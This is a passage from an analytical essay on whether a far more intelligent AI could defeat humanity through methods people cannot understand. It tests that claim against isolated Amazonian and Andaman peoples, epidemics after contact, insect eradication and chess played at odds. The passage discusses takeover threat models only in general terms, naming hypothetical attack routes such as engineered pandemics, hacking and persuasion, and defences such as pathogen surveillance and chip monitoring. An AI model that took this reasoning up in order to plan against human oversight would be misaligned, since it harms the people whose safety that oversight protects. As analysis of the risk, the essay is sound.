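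The East India Company is the most useful addition, because it lost one war in India and later won another. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal empire, which then ruled most of India. By 1690 it had lost, and it had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. In 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, Robert Clive won with about 3,000 men against some 50,000. Two thirds of his soldiers were Indian, and he had made a secret deal with an enemy commander, Mir Jafar, who kept a large part of the opposing army out of the fight. British guns and drill had improved since the first war, but the Mughal empire had changed much more, breaking up into rival states. The Company could now borrow from Indian bankers and ally with Indian nobles who wanted its help against their own ruler.

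## Checking the analogy with isolated peoples

Isolated peoples, groups that avoid sustained contact with outside society, still live beside far stronger states. Both sides of the argument about AI can cite them. One side can point out that a modern army could overwhelm any of these groups in a day, so a large gap seems to give decisive power. The other can cite the groups' survival as evidence that a weaker party can hold out.

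### Who they are and what threatens them

The label "uncontacted" is misleading. *Demographic and health attributes of the Nahua* cites Peru's legal definition of isolated peoples, which covers both groups that never developed lasting relations with the rest of society and those that broke them off. Many of these groups in the western Amazon probably descend from people who fled upriver around 1900, when rubber traders enslaved and killed thousands. Most have metal tools, which they traded for, took from nearby villages or found.

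The campaign group Survival International, in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), counted at least 196 isolated groups in ten countries. Of these, 187 live in the Amazon, eight in Asia and the Pacific, and one in Paraguay. Brazil has 124. The largest group, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 members, while some groups have only a few survivors. Survival estimated only 70 groups in 2000 and attributes the rise mainly to better evidence.

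Governments recognise fewer isolated peoples than Survival lists. Survival lists 28 groups in Peru, but Heredia Flores (2018), in *Experiencias indígenas sobre un proceso de contacto*, reports that the Peruvian state recognised at least 17 isolated peoples. The two figures may not be comparable, since one people can include several separate groups. Officials can also have reasons not to recognise a people. According to Survival, members of Jair Bolsonaro's government in Brazil suppressed evidence of people in the Ituna Itatá territory so that ranchers could have the land.

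The figures for present threats also come from Survival, which is a campaign group. It says logging threatens 64% of the groups, mining 41%, drug trafficking 32%, agribusiness 23% and missionaries 16%. It warns that almost half of the groups could be gone within ten years if nobody stops the invasions. Nobody can check that forecast against population records, because there are hardly any. But the list does show that most of the outsiders want timber, gold, pasture or an unwatched route for cocaine, and that few apart from the missionaries want anything from the people themselves.

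### Deaths after contact

Disease has usually killed more people than violence. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that struck 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people. The median epidemic killed 18% of the population within a year. The mean was 25%, and the worst killed 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three quarters of the epidemics.

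Small populations make these epidemics worse. Measles can't keep circulating among a few hundred people, so it spreads through the group and dies out. By the time it returns, most of those who became immune have died of old age, and almost everyone falls ill at once. Too few people are then well enough to hunt, fetch water or look after the children. Researchers disagree about whether inherited differences in immunity add to the danger.

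Survival's figures are much higher and inconsistent. Its summary puts the usual death toll from disease among newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon at more than 80%. A later chapter makes the narrower claim that three quarters of the peoples who survived contact lost more than 80% of their population. Survival's figures are higher than Walker's partly because they cover total losses instead of single epidemics. Six epidemics in a row, each killing 25%, would leave 18% of a population if nobody was born in between. But Walker and colleagues found that epidemics were about seven years apart on average, which leaves time for many births, so violence and the loss of land probably explain part of the larger figure.

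Death rates after first contact have fallen, from 24% a year for a contact in 1963 to 10% for one in 2015, according to the model Walker and colleagues fitted to the records. The recent estimate is based on little data, since only four of the epidemics happened after 2000 and two of those were hepatitis, which kills few people. Kim Hill, one of the three researchers, also drew on his own observations. When a band of 25 Ache people in Paraguay came into contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave them antibiotics and food, and one person died. In another Ache community, many people died after missionaries who had provided care for a year went on holiday.

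*Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* concludes from this record that contact need not be devastating if health workers organise it well. Sydney Possuelo, who led the Brazilian government's work with isolated peoples, had believed the same. In 1981 he assembled doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter before contact with the Arara, but people still died. Brazil later adopted a policy of no contact. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Hill's successes depended on carers who stayed for years, and the loggers and miners who now make many contacts bring no doctors.

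### The Nahua of Peru

The Nahua, also called the Yora, lived on remote headwaters in south-eastern Peru and shot arrows at outsiders until 1984. Dagget (1991), in *Dilemas que se presentan en los primeros contactos con un grupo étnico*, describes what happened that year from the point of view of the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a missionary organisation. In Dagget's account, some loggers met three Nahua men in April and offered to take them downriver to the town of Sepahua. The men received clothes, axes and machetes and then went home. Heredia Flores writes instead that the loggers captured four people.

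In June four men, two of them from the first trip, asked a passing oil-company boat to take them back to Sepahua. Many people in the town had colds. Within a week two of the visitors and their interpreter, a man from the related Yaminahua people, were coughing. A doctor gave them antibiotics and told them to spend at least ten days hunting on the way home so that they would not infect their families, but they went straight home.

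On 5 August a medical team reached the worst-hit camp and found up to 25 people, some unconscious and others too weak to look for food or firewood. They had pneumonia, and many also had malaria and parasites. As more people arrived, the team treated 180 to 200, about 130 of them gravely ill. Some died in its care, and Dagget reports that as many as 25 others may have died in the surrounding forest.

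Other accounts give far higher tolls. Survival International's *Loggers poised to overrun uncontacted Indians* reports 50 to 100 deaths, and its *Uncontacted Peoples* reports that more than half the population died. The Peruvian Indigenous federation AIDESEP puts the loss at 46% in *Marco normativo sobre pueblos indígenas en situación de aislamiento y contacto inicial* (2026). If the 200 people in Dagget's account were nearly all the survivors, a 46% loss would mean about 170 deaths. Later deaths may explain some of the gap, because Hill recalls that dozens of Nahua died within a few weeks when missionaries who had been caring for them went on leave. Nobody had counted the Nahua before 1984, so the true share who died is unknown.

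The Nahua survived as a people. Dominican nuns counted 314 of them in 2006, and by 2020 their main settlement had 391 residents, according to The Week's *Coronavirus reaches remote Amazon tribe left devastated by flu deaths*.

Nobody needed to attack the Nahua to do this. The oil company wanted oil, the loggers wanted timber, and the four men on the boat wanted to trade and live in peace. As with smallpox in Mexico and Peru, the outsiders' advantage was immunity rather than understanding. To limit the harm, the regional prefect ordered strangers to stay out and the agriculture ministry banned logging in the area, but neither order had any effect.

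### North Sentinel Island

The best-known isolated people, the Sentinelese, live on an Indian island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal. Outsiders guess that there are between 50 and 200 of them, and don't know what the islanders call themselves.

The islanders have turned visitors away for well over a century. In 1880 a British party landed and carried off an elderly couple and four children. The couple soon fell ill and died, and the British sent the children back with presents. Indian officials began leaving gifts on the beach in 1967. In 1974 they brought a film crew, a doll and a live pig; the islanders speared the doll and the pig and shot one of the filmmakers in the thigh. In January 1991 the islanders accepted coconuts from Indian anthropologists without violence, but India stopped the visits later in the decade. Indian law now forbids anyone to come within about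 nine kilometres of the island, and the coast guard patrols the water.

People still reach the island. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore while they slept. In November 2018 John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid fishermen to take him there illegally. The islanders drove him off with arrows the first time he tried to land, and killed him when he came back. The police arrested people who had helped him but did not pursue the islanders, and they gave up trying to recover his body.

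The Sentinelese defeated an unarmed man, not India. India has more than 1.4 billion people and a navy, and it could land soldiers whenever it chose, as the British did with much poorer equipment. It has never made a serious effort to defeat the Sentinelese, just as Australia never made a serious effort to defeat the emus in the Emu War.

The fate of the other Andaman peoples supports this reading. They had bows too, and some of them fought the British, who wanted the larger islands for a penal colony and settled there in 1858. By Survival's figures, the Great Andamanese have fallen from almost 7,000 to about 50, the Onge lost 85% of their population, and the Jangil died out. North Sentinel, by contrast, had no natural harbour and little that outsiders wanted.

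The arrows have still made a difference by keeping away visitors who could bring influenza. Survival thinks the islanders' hostility probably saved them from extinction. This is plausible, since even a small risk of death deters most fishermen and tourists, though it is not enough to deter people who expect a large profit. In 2024 Mashco Piro archers killed two loggers in Peru. A year later the logging company was back at work and a bridge was being built near the Mashco Piro's land, according to The Independent's *Uncontacted Amazon tribe enters another village*.

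India shows less restraint elsewhere. Its government guards North Sentinel but plans a huge port on Great Nicobar, a larger island to the south and the home of the Shompen, most of whom avoid outsiders. The Shompen are as easy to conquer as the Sentinelese, but their island lies near a major shipping route.

### What they can recognise as a threat

Isolated peoples understand well the danger that gunmen pose. In 1964 hired killers murdered at least 60 of the Juma in Brazil, and the few survivors withdrew deeper into the forest. Karapiru, an Awá man, escaped a massacre in about 1977 with a bullet wound in his back, then spent a decade alone and walked more than 400 miles to avoid ranchers. Groups that want to be left alone block their paths with crossed spears, set traps and move camp. The Ayoreo of Paraguay and Bolivia have a word for white people that means "people who do things that do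 not make sense", but they knew to run from a bulldozer without needing to understand it.

The danger of a friendly meeting can be harder to judge. In 1973 a group of 69 Cinta Larga people in Brazil visited a town after some of their men had followed the sound of an aeroplane there. Disease killed 38 of them, and the survivors carried it home. Loggers contacted the Murunahua of Peru in the 1990s, and a Murunahua man later told Survival that his people had not known what a cold was.

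People can notice that sickness follows strangers without having a theory of germs. Many groups avoid outsiders partly because they remember what earlier meetings did to them, and their caution is medically sound. But a man who knows only to avoid strangers wouldn't know that he should keep away from his own family for ten days when he has a slight cough. The Nahua travellers heard that advice, but it came from people they had just met and relied on an idea that was new to them.

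Mercury poisoning comes with even less warning. Gold miners use mercury to separate gold from river mud, and it builds up in fish without changing how they taste. People downstream can see the muddy water and the felled trees, but not the mercury, and its effects come slowly. Even the stronger party may need a laboratory to detect it. When the Nahua, who by then had long been in contact with outsiders, turned out to have mercury in their bodies, Indigenous leaders complained that the Peruvian state could not identify its source.

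Some of the most important threats to isolated peoples are decisions made in offices. On 4 September 2025 a Peruvian government commission rejected the study needed to create a reserve at Yavarí Mirim, for which Indigenous organisations had campaigned for more than twenty years, according to AIDESEP. Associated Press' *Peru's move to reconsider protections for uncontacted Mashco Piro raises fears* reports that the commission has also reopened a 2016 study that recommended enlarging the Mashco Piro's reserve. Logging concessions overlap with the land that would be added. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights scheduled a hearing on Peru's treatment of the Mashco Piro for 24 and 25 September 2026, according to Exitosa Noticias' *Captan a decenas de indígenas Mashco Piro cerca de concesiones madereras* (2026). The Mashco Piro can hear the logging machines, but they presumably don't know that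 judges in Uruguay are discussing them.

Isolated peoples are equally unaware of what protects them. In 1998 Brazil recognised the Massaco territory for the people who live there, before any outsider had seen them. The Sentinelese probably don't know about the law that keeps boats away. They lack this information but are capable of understanding it. Neighbouring peoples, some of whom came into contact with outsiders only a generation or two ago, now lobby governments and bring court cases over land.

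### Equal minds, unequal knowledge

People who grow up in isolation and later join the wider society learn its languages and politics within a lifetime. Alex Tinyú was a child when settlers and armed groups invaded the land of his people, the Nukak of Colombia, in the late 1980s, and he now speaks publicly for their rights. MacLennan (2002), in *Kaiwo Serjali*, describes the Nahua as quick to adapt after contact, even though others made decisions about their lives without consulting them. Dagget infers that the Nahua had taken iron tools from their neighbours long before contact, because pilots who flew over their land in the early 1970s saw gardens much larger than anyone could clear with stone axes.

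In the forest, outsiders lack knowledge that isolated peoples have. Ngu Surira, a Cinta Larga woman whose husband died after the visit of 1973, taught herself to hunt with a bow and raised two sons alone for more than twenty years. Few of the loggers who found her could have done the same. But she had no way to stop a bulldozer or cure influenza, which killed her younger son soon after they moved to a village. The two sides know different things, and only the outsiders' knowledge has produced antibiotics, chainsaws and title deeds.

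People on both sides are equally intelligent, so these cases show what a knowledge gap can do but aren't direct evidence about an intelligence gap. Even the effect of knowledge is hard to isolate, because the difference in population is so large. Peru has about 34 million people, or some 45,000 for every Mashco Piro. A state with that advantage could seize their land even if both sides had only bows.

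If less knowledge is enough to leave a people at the mercy of their neighbours, it is reasonable to think that less intelligence as well could only make things worse, as long as the neighbours also have more people, territory and supplies. The same conclusion doesn't follow when the more intelligent party starts with none of these advantages, even if it is much more intelligent.

A knowledge gap also differs from an intelligence gap because teaching can close it. A Nahua child can go to school in Sepahua and learn what a virus is and how a logging concession works, but a chimpanzee couldn't learn these things at any school.

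## Can harm come by methods the victim cannot understand?

Unlike an ant, the Nahua travellers of 1984 could have learned how a cold spreads. People who warn about AI often compare humans to the ant, even though the evidence they give fits the travellers' situation.

### Three grades

The grades differ in how much explaining it would take to remove the victim's ignorance.

An *unknown instance* belongs to a kind of danger that the victim already knows. A bank's engineers know that software has flaws and that thieves exploit them, but they haven't found the flaw in their own login page. The thief could explain it to them in one sentence. The online post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* uses undiscovered flaws to argue that a superintelligence's behaviour would not be "unfathomable". Nobody can list the flaws that remain, but it is safe to predict that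 a better searcher would find more.

An *unknown mechanism* works by natural laws the victim has not learned. Suppose an enemy hid a radioactive source in a medieval army's camp, as strong as the caesium that scavengers took from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. Within roughly an hour, a soldier sleeping a metre away would receive a dose that kills about half of untreated people. At five metres, the same dose would take about a day, because radiation weakens with the square of the distance. The men would vomit, seem to recover, and die weeks later. Their physicians would suspect poison or bad air, and would need years of lessons, starting with atoms, to understand the true cause.

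A *missing concept* is one that the victim could never be taught. For example, a city council approves a car park, and a year later a digger destroys an ants' nest. The ants can feel the ground shake and may carry their young away, but nobody could teach them what a council is.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, defines an agent as "strongly" uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. Its example is somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand running river water over a surface, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because he doesn't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands. Even without knowing the mechanism, he could tell that the machine worked once it was running, because he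 would feel the cold air.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky has long used chess to argue that people can have grounds to predict a defeat even if nobody can describe the method. Soares gave a version of this argument on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). When a six-year-old plays Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, Soares can predict that Carlsen will win, but not what the board will look like just before he does.

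Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why someone can predict that a machine will win without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Programmers who build a machine that plays better than they do must therefore expect its moves to surprise them. But the more they trust its strength, the more confident they can be that it will win.

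An attack can be possible even if nobody can describe it in advance, but that doesn't show it would succeed. People are confident that Magnus Carlsen will win at chess because he has played thousands of games against opponents of known strength, and even so they would be less confident if he started with enough of his pieces missing. There is no such record for a superintelligence against humanity.

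Carlsen's moves are also only unknown instances. The child knows the rules and could list every legal move in a typical position, since there are only a few dozen. Nobody could list every possible action in the real world, so a stronger party has more room to surprise a weaker one there, but this also makes chess a less reliable guide to the result of a real conflict.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by distinguishing easy calls from hard calls. According to *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of their book, they compare the defeat of humanity to an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt without knowing where each molecule will be in ten minutes. Similarly, they think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. Quirk agrees that it could, but objects that the comparison suggests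 the certainty of a natural law. Physicists can explain why almost every possible path of the molecules ends in melted ice, but nobody has done the same for the possible paths of a conflict with an AI. The book itself mentions an easy call that turned out to be wrong. When the flight attendant Vesna Vulović's airliner broke up in the air in 1972, anyone would have predicted that she would die, but she survived.

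Quirk also notes that there may be many routes to victory and that only one has to work. If there were fifty independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But real routes share requirements. If all fifty need a laboratory and the AI can't use one, all fifty fail. An early failure may also alert the defenders.

The post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* uses the chess argument against a critic who had examined biological weapons, hacking and persuasion and found none of them certain to succeed. It replies that whatever method a misaligned superintelligence chose would probably be better than any specific plan people can come up with. That is reasonable, since the superintelligence could choose from our plans as well as its own, but even the best available plan may not be good enough to succeed.

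### Guns and refrigerators

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", a line quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*. They say this has usually happened when groups with different levels of technology met, and compare it to "the Aztecs facing down guns".

The Aztecs adapted to guns during the war with Spain without knowing why gunpowder explodes. They had bows and spear-throwers of their own, and they could see what a gun did the first time someone fired one. The Nahuatl account in the Florentine Codex, which Indigenous scholars compiled with a Spanish friar decades later, describes how warriors learned to run in zigzags and to drop to the ground when a cannon was about to fire. They still lost, but guns were only one of several reasons.

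The example therefore supports the prediction that people would be surprised much more than the idea that they would stay baffled. Quirk mentions another illustration from the same chapter, an ancient blacksmith who learns to build a refrigerator. If the blacksmith can follow the instructions, he lacks knowledge, not the ability to understand.

### Cats, cows and ants

*AGI Analogies* (2018), a personal essay, gives a closer example of a victim that lacks the concept behind the method used against it. Two cats agree to sit still whatever happens, but a human gets them to move with a laser pointer. No cat would think of manipulating another cat with a dot of light, and neither cat recognises the dot as an attack. The essay adds that cows got people to feed and house them by being delicious, which no human would think of as a strategy or try to resist.

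Cats do chase laser dots, so that example describes a real weakness. The example of cows does not show what the essay intends, because the cows had no plan. A victim can fail to recognise an influence that nobody designed, so this failure does not show how much intelligence was behind the influence.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed the ant comparison furthest. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he asks how ants could have given humans instructions that served the ants' interests. He chose an analogy because a human cannot give an example of an option that no human could have thought of. He wrote a series of short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants in different ways.

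In one memoir, the humans enjoy killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, then release the anteaters beside ant colonies and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Conitzer concludes that people might likewise "never know, or even be able to know, what hit us". In another memoir, the humans are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but are not allowed to use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse.

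Conitzer assumes that an AI would be so far ahead and asks what would follow. He does not offer the memoirs as evidence for that assumption. He also describes a more modest AI that is better than people in only some respects and might still kill everyone, for instance by quickly releasing an organism. Such an AI would not need any concept that people lack. He finds this scenario more realistic than the view that AI will end up only slightly beyond human understanding.

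People already kill ants by methods the ants cannot understand. Poisoned bait acts slowly enough for workers to carry it home and share it with the queen. In the 1960s and 1970s, American authorities spread such bait over tens of millions of hectares of the South to eradicate the red imported fire ant. The campaign failed even though the ants could not understand it. The poison built up in wildlife, regulators stopped its use, and the fire ants kept spreading.

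### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

Vinding thinks humans are in a different position from chimpanzees and ants because humans have general concepts. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, and our sciences of computation, behaviour and the brain apply to many possible minds, including minds more capable than our own.

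The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, tests this on the extreme case of a civilisation that has turned a whole solar system into a computer. Physics limits how much computing it could do with its star's energy. The speed of light sets a minimum delay for messages between two such systems, and game theory suggests that patterns inside them would compete for resources. Humans can work these things out, but a chimpanzee can't work out anything comparable about a human city.

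Physical limits are useful to a defender because they hold for any attacker, however intelligent. A hidden factory, for example, still needs energy and gives off heat. But a defender can know these limits and still not know what the attacker plans to do, just as someone who knows the speed of light can work out that a message from the nearest star takes at least four years to arrive, but not what it will say.

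The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Part of his case comes from computing, where a simple general-purpose computer can run any program that a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. If minds are like this, a superintelligence could be faster than people and remember more, though people could use computers to make up some of the difference. But the superintelligence could not have an idea that people were unable to understand, so humans would have no missing concepts in the sense used here.

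The computing part of Deutsch's argument proves less than he needs, because a person can carry out every step of a computation without understanding it. Somebody with a pencil could in principle do the arithmetic that AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, uses to choose a single move. By a rough count, that is more than ten trillion multiplications, which would take about four million years at one every ten seconds. At the end, the person would know which move the program chose but might have no idea why it was good.

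Conitzer thinks something important may lie beyond human understanding. He cites quantum physics, for which people still lack a good intuition a century after its discovery. But people understand quantum theory well enough to design lasers and transistors with it. They can therefore predict what a device will do, which is what matters in a conflict.

Chess is a harder case for Deutsch. Computers have worked backwards from checkmate through every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves against the best defence. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote of similar endings that a grandmaster would play them no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. People know the rules and can check every move, yet most moves seem to have no purpose. But there may be no explanation for even a better mind to grasp. The computer only looks up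 the result in a table and doesn't understand the ending either. Deutsch's claim covers only what can be explained, so it could be true even if some winning methods made no sense to anyone.

### Understanding in time

Even if Deutsch is right, a party that would need fifty years of study to understand an attack will still lose if the attack takes a week.

An attacker does not need methods beyond the victims' understanding if the victims notice the danger late enough. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, had been spreading among people for decades before American doctors described the first cases in June 1981. It spread undetected because infected people usually stay well for years. The virus was new to doctors, but they already knew about viruses, blood and sexual transmission, so they had every concept they needed to understand it. Researchers isolated the virus in 1983, but effective combinations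 of drugs arrived only in 1996, when millions of people had already died.

A large difference in speed, as in Vinge's story of the prisoner, would leave even less time. A commenter on *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* imagines people steering a distant robot among aliens so slow that a month for the people is about a thirtieth of a second for the aliens. If humans were the slow side, they could have all the concepts they needed but no chance to use them, except when the fast side had to wait for slower events, as Vinge's prisoner did.

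### Defence without understanding

Victims can also defend themselves against things they don't understand. In 1377 Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to make travellers from plague areas wait for a month outside the city. Its officials had noticed that the disease arrived with people and goods, but they knew nothing of bacteria, and nobody identified the one that causes plague until 1894. Isolation helped, although rats and fleas could slip past the guards. In 1720 the authorities at Marseille let valuable cargo ashore too early from a ship on which several men had died, and plague killed nearly half the city's people.

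Animals can also avoid a threat without knowing how to make the weapon involved. In 2007 Lucy Bates and colleagues reported that elephants at Amboseli in Kenya fled from the smell of cloth that Maasai men had worn, and reacted less to cloth from Kamba farmers. Young Maasai men sometimes spear elephants, while Kamba farmers seldom do.

A population can even develop some resistance to a method that its members cannot understand, without any individual learning. In Japan, entomologists released sterile males to eradicate the melon fly, as Americans had done with the screwworm. On Okinawa, the wild females became less willing to mate with the sterile males, but the programme still eradicated the fly.

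In Goiânia, the scavengers sold the radioactive source to a scrapyard owner, who admired its blue glow and shared out pieces among family and friends. His wife, Maria Gabriela Ferreira, noticed that people around her were all falling ill, suspected the glowing powder and took the remains to a clinic in a bag. She had identified the cause without knowing what radiation was, and her visit led to the discovery of the contamination, but she and three others died a few weeks later. A medieval commander might likewise have moved his camp away from a place where men kept falling sick, without understanding why they did.

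People can also build detectors for dangers they do not understand. Gas companies add a strong smell to natural gas, which is odorless, so that anyone can notice a leak and leave the house without understanding combustion. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes something comparable for disease in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity. He argues that if enough places read the genetic code of viruses in real time, a biological weapon could hardly spread around the world unnoticed. He expects this to catch even an attack that combines several pandemics with chemicals that are harmless separately. Such monitoring can flag an unfamiliar genetic sequence because it is becoming more common, before anyone knows what it does.

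Such a system would be a good defence against unknown instances of a known kind of threat, provided governments built it before they needed it. But it would not detect a weapon without genes. People have to choose what the system measures, so automatic detection still depends on knowing roughly what kind of threat to expect.

Most of these defences also required practice. Ragusa introduced its waiting period almost thirty years after the Black Death, and elephants learned to avoid Maasai men because earlier encounters had left survivors. The moa had no chance to learn this way. Soares argues on Clearer Thinking that humanity's first theories are always slightly wrong and that a superintelligence would allow no second attempt. If so, people could not learn from experience as the elephants did. But that depends on the AI's first serious attack succeeding. If early attempts were weak or visible,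 people could learn from them.

### What the record supports

| Case | What the weaker party did not understand | Grade | Did the stronger party understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush at Cajamarca | That armed men were hiding around the square | Unknown instance | Yes |
| Guns in Mexico | Why gunpowder explodes | Unknown mechanism | Only how to use it |
| Smallpox in Mexico | What carried the disease | Unknown mechanism | No |
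| Colds among the Nahua | How a mild illness could endanger their families | Unknown mechanism | The doctors did |
| Peruvian rulings on reserves | How distant officials decide who may use the land | Unknown mechanism, though a legal one | Yes |
| Sterile screwworms | Everything about the plan | Missing concept | Yes |
| Poisoned bait for ants | Everything about the plan | Missing concept | Yes |

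The fastest victory in the table, at Cajamarca, relied on the least mysterious method. The Incas knew what an ambush was.

Insects are the only victims listed under "missing concept". A fly understands a swatter no better than it understands a sterile mate, so its ignorance can't explain why releasing sterile mates can clear flies from half a continent while a swatter kills one fly. No case in the record shows a party capable of general reasoning losing to a method it could never have learned to understand.

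Some critics say that a claim about unimaginable methods can't be tested. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments and unexamined premises where an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This complaint is partly right. No list of blocked methods can refute the claim that an unknown method exists, because a method not on the list might work.

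Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review, objects that leaving out the details causes a practical problem, because the right policy depends on how an AI might take over. Yudkowsky and Soares want strict monitoring of computer chips, and the review traces this to specific beliefs, for example that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. A reader who accepts only that the method is unknowable has no reason to prefer chip monitoring to better laboratory security.

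When challenged on Clearer Thinking that his claims could not be tested, Soares imagined a nation that tries out a future dictator for a week in a monitored village. Good behaviour there would prove little, because a tyrant would behave well too. This is a fair point about motives, which someone can hide, but it is less convincing about power, because researchers can study what AI systems can do and whether experts can follow how they do it.

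*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes by the AI-risk researcher Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could literally defeat humanity without using methods beyond human understanding. Evidence that humans aren't missing any concepts an AI could exploit would therefore not refute this argument.

Evidence for a missing concept would have to rule out the simpler explanations. It would need to show that an AI's method works repeatedly and that experts still cannot say why, even with the full record, plenty of time and the AI's help. It would also need to show that another AI has learned the explanation and used it to solve a new problem. Otherwise the method might be like the 549-move chess ending, which may have no explanation to learn.

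An early test suggests, however, that people can be taught at least some of what a program far stronger than any human has discovered. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess, and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions that called for the same ideas. Four players is a very small sample, and the researchers had selected ideas that seemed teachable.

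## Measuring how far skill makes up for fewer resources: chess at odds

The two sides in most real conflicts differ in several ways at once, so nobody can say how much of Cortés's success came from skill and how much from steel, allies and smallpox. Chess allows a cleaner test because ratings measure players' skill, each piece has an approximate value, and the players can agree to start with some of the stronger player's pieces missing. The result of such an odds game shows how much skill makes up for a known shortage of resources.

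By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. A full set without the king is worth 39 points.

### From ratings to chances

The number for skill is the Elo rating. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)).

The rating scale is logarithmic, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, so equal steps in rating multiply a player's strength by the same factor. A player rated 400 points higher should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points higher should score a hundred.

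Stockfish 14, a version of one of the strongest chess programs, has an estimated rating of 3549. A casual player rated 1100 is 2,449 points behind. Dividing by 400 gives 6.12, and 10 to the power of 6.12 is about 1.3 million. The casual player can therefore expect one point from about every 1.3 million games, though nobody has played enough games to check this.

The formula can also estimate a rating from a result. In November 2025 Leela, another very strong program, played 31 slow games without one of its rooks against people with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 22 points to 9. The logarithm of 22/9 is 0.388, and 400 times that is 155. Leela without a rook therefore performed like a player with all the pieces and a rating of 2166 + 155 = 2321, roughly the level of a strong club champion. With so few games, luck could have moved this estimate by more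 than a hundred points in either direction.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how many pieces Stockfish had to give up before an ordinary player could beat it. Titotal's rating was about 1100, converted from online ratings. Stockfish played at the strongest setting on the chess site Lichess, with one second to calculate each move.

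| Missing from Stockfish's side | Value in points | Games reported | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | A few | 0% |
| Rook | 5 | About 50 | 2% |
| Two bishops | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| Queen | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The 50% is a rough estimate, since a player whose true win rate was 20% or 80% could easily win two games out of four. But the difference between the results at queen odds and rook odds is too large to be luck.

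The rook helped titotal less than its five points suggest because it starts in a corner, behind other pieces, and usually comes into play late. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on level terms, and Stockfish used that time to win back most of the difference. Resources are of little help against a skilled opponent until their owner can use them.

With an extra queen, titotal followed a simple plan of avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make it 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and leave Stockfish far fewer pieces to set traps with.

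Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used chess to argue that humanity could not expect to beat a superintelligence. Titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish, and that a hostile AI, if people discovered it early, might similarly be much more intelligent than they were but have far fewer resources.

The experiment is a sound reply to the claim that the more intelligent side must always win, but it gives an oddly high value for an extra queen. By the Elo formula, someone who scores 90% against a 3549-rated opponent is playing at about 3930, so the queen was worth some 2,800 rating points to a casual player. Extra pieces are normally worth less to weaker players, who soon lose them again by accident. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to a player rated around 2400, about 600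 to a student rated 1800 who plays against him, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Titotal's father, a good club player, won many of their games without his queen when titotal was a child. Stockfish couldn't do that against an untrained adult, partly because the adult was more skilled than a child, but perhaps also because Stockfish is bad at playing from behind. Titotal half suspected this, and suggested that a human grandmaster might do better than the program by choosing traps that an amateur would fall into.

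### Programs trained to play from behind

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free program built on the ideas behind AlphaZero, and in ordinary chess it is about as strong as Stockfish. Early in 2024 its developers had Leela, without any special training, give odds to strong players. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, a version that started without its queen against opponents missing a knight performed at about 2250 on Lichess's rating scale in games of moderate length, and a version that started without its queen against a full set of pieces reached about 1800.

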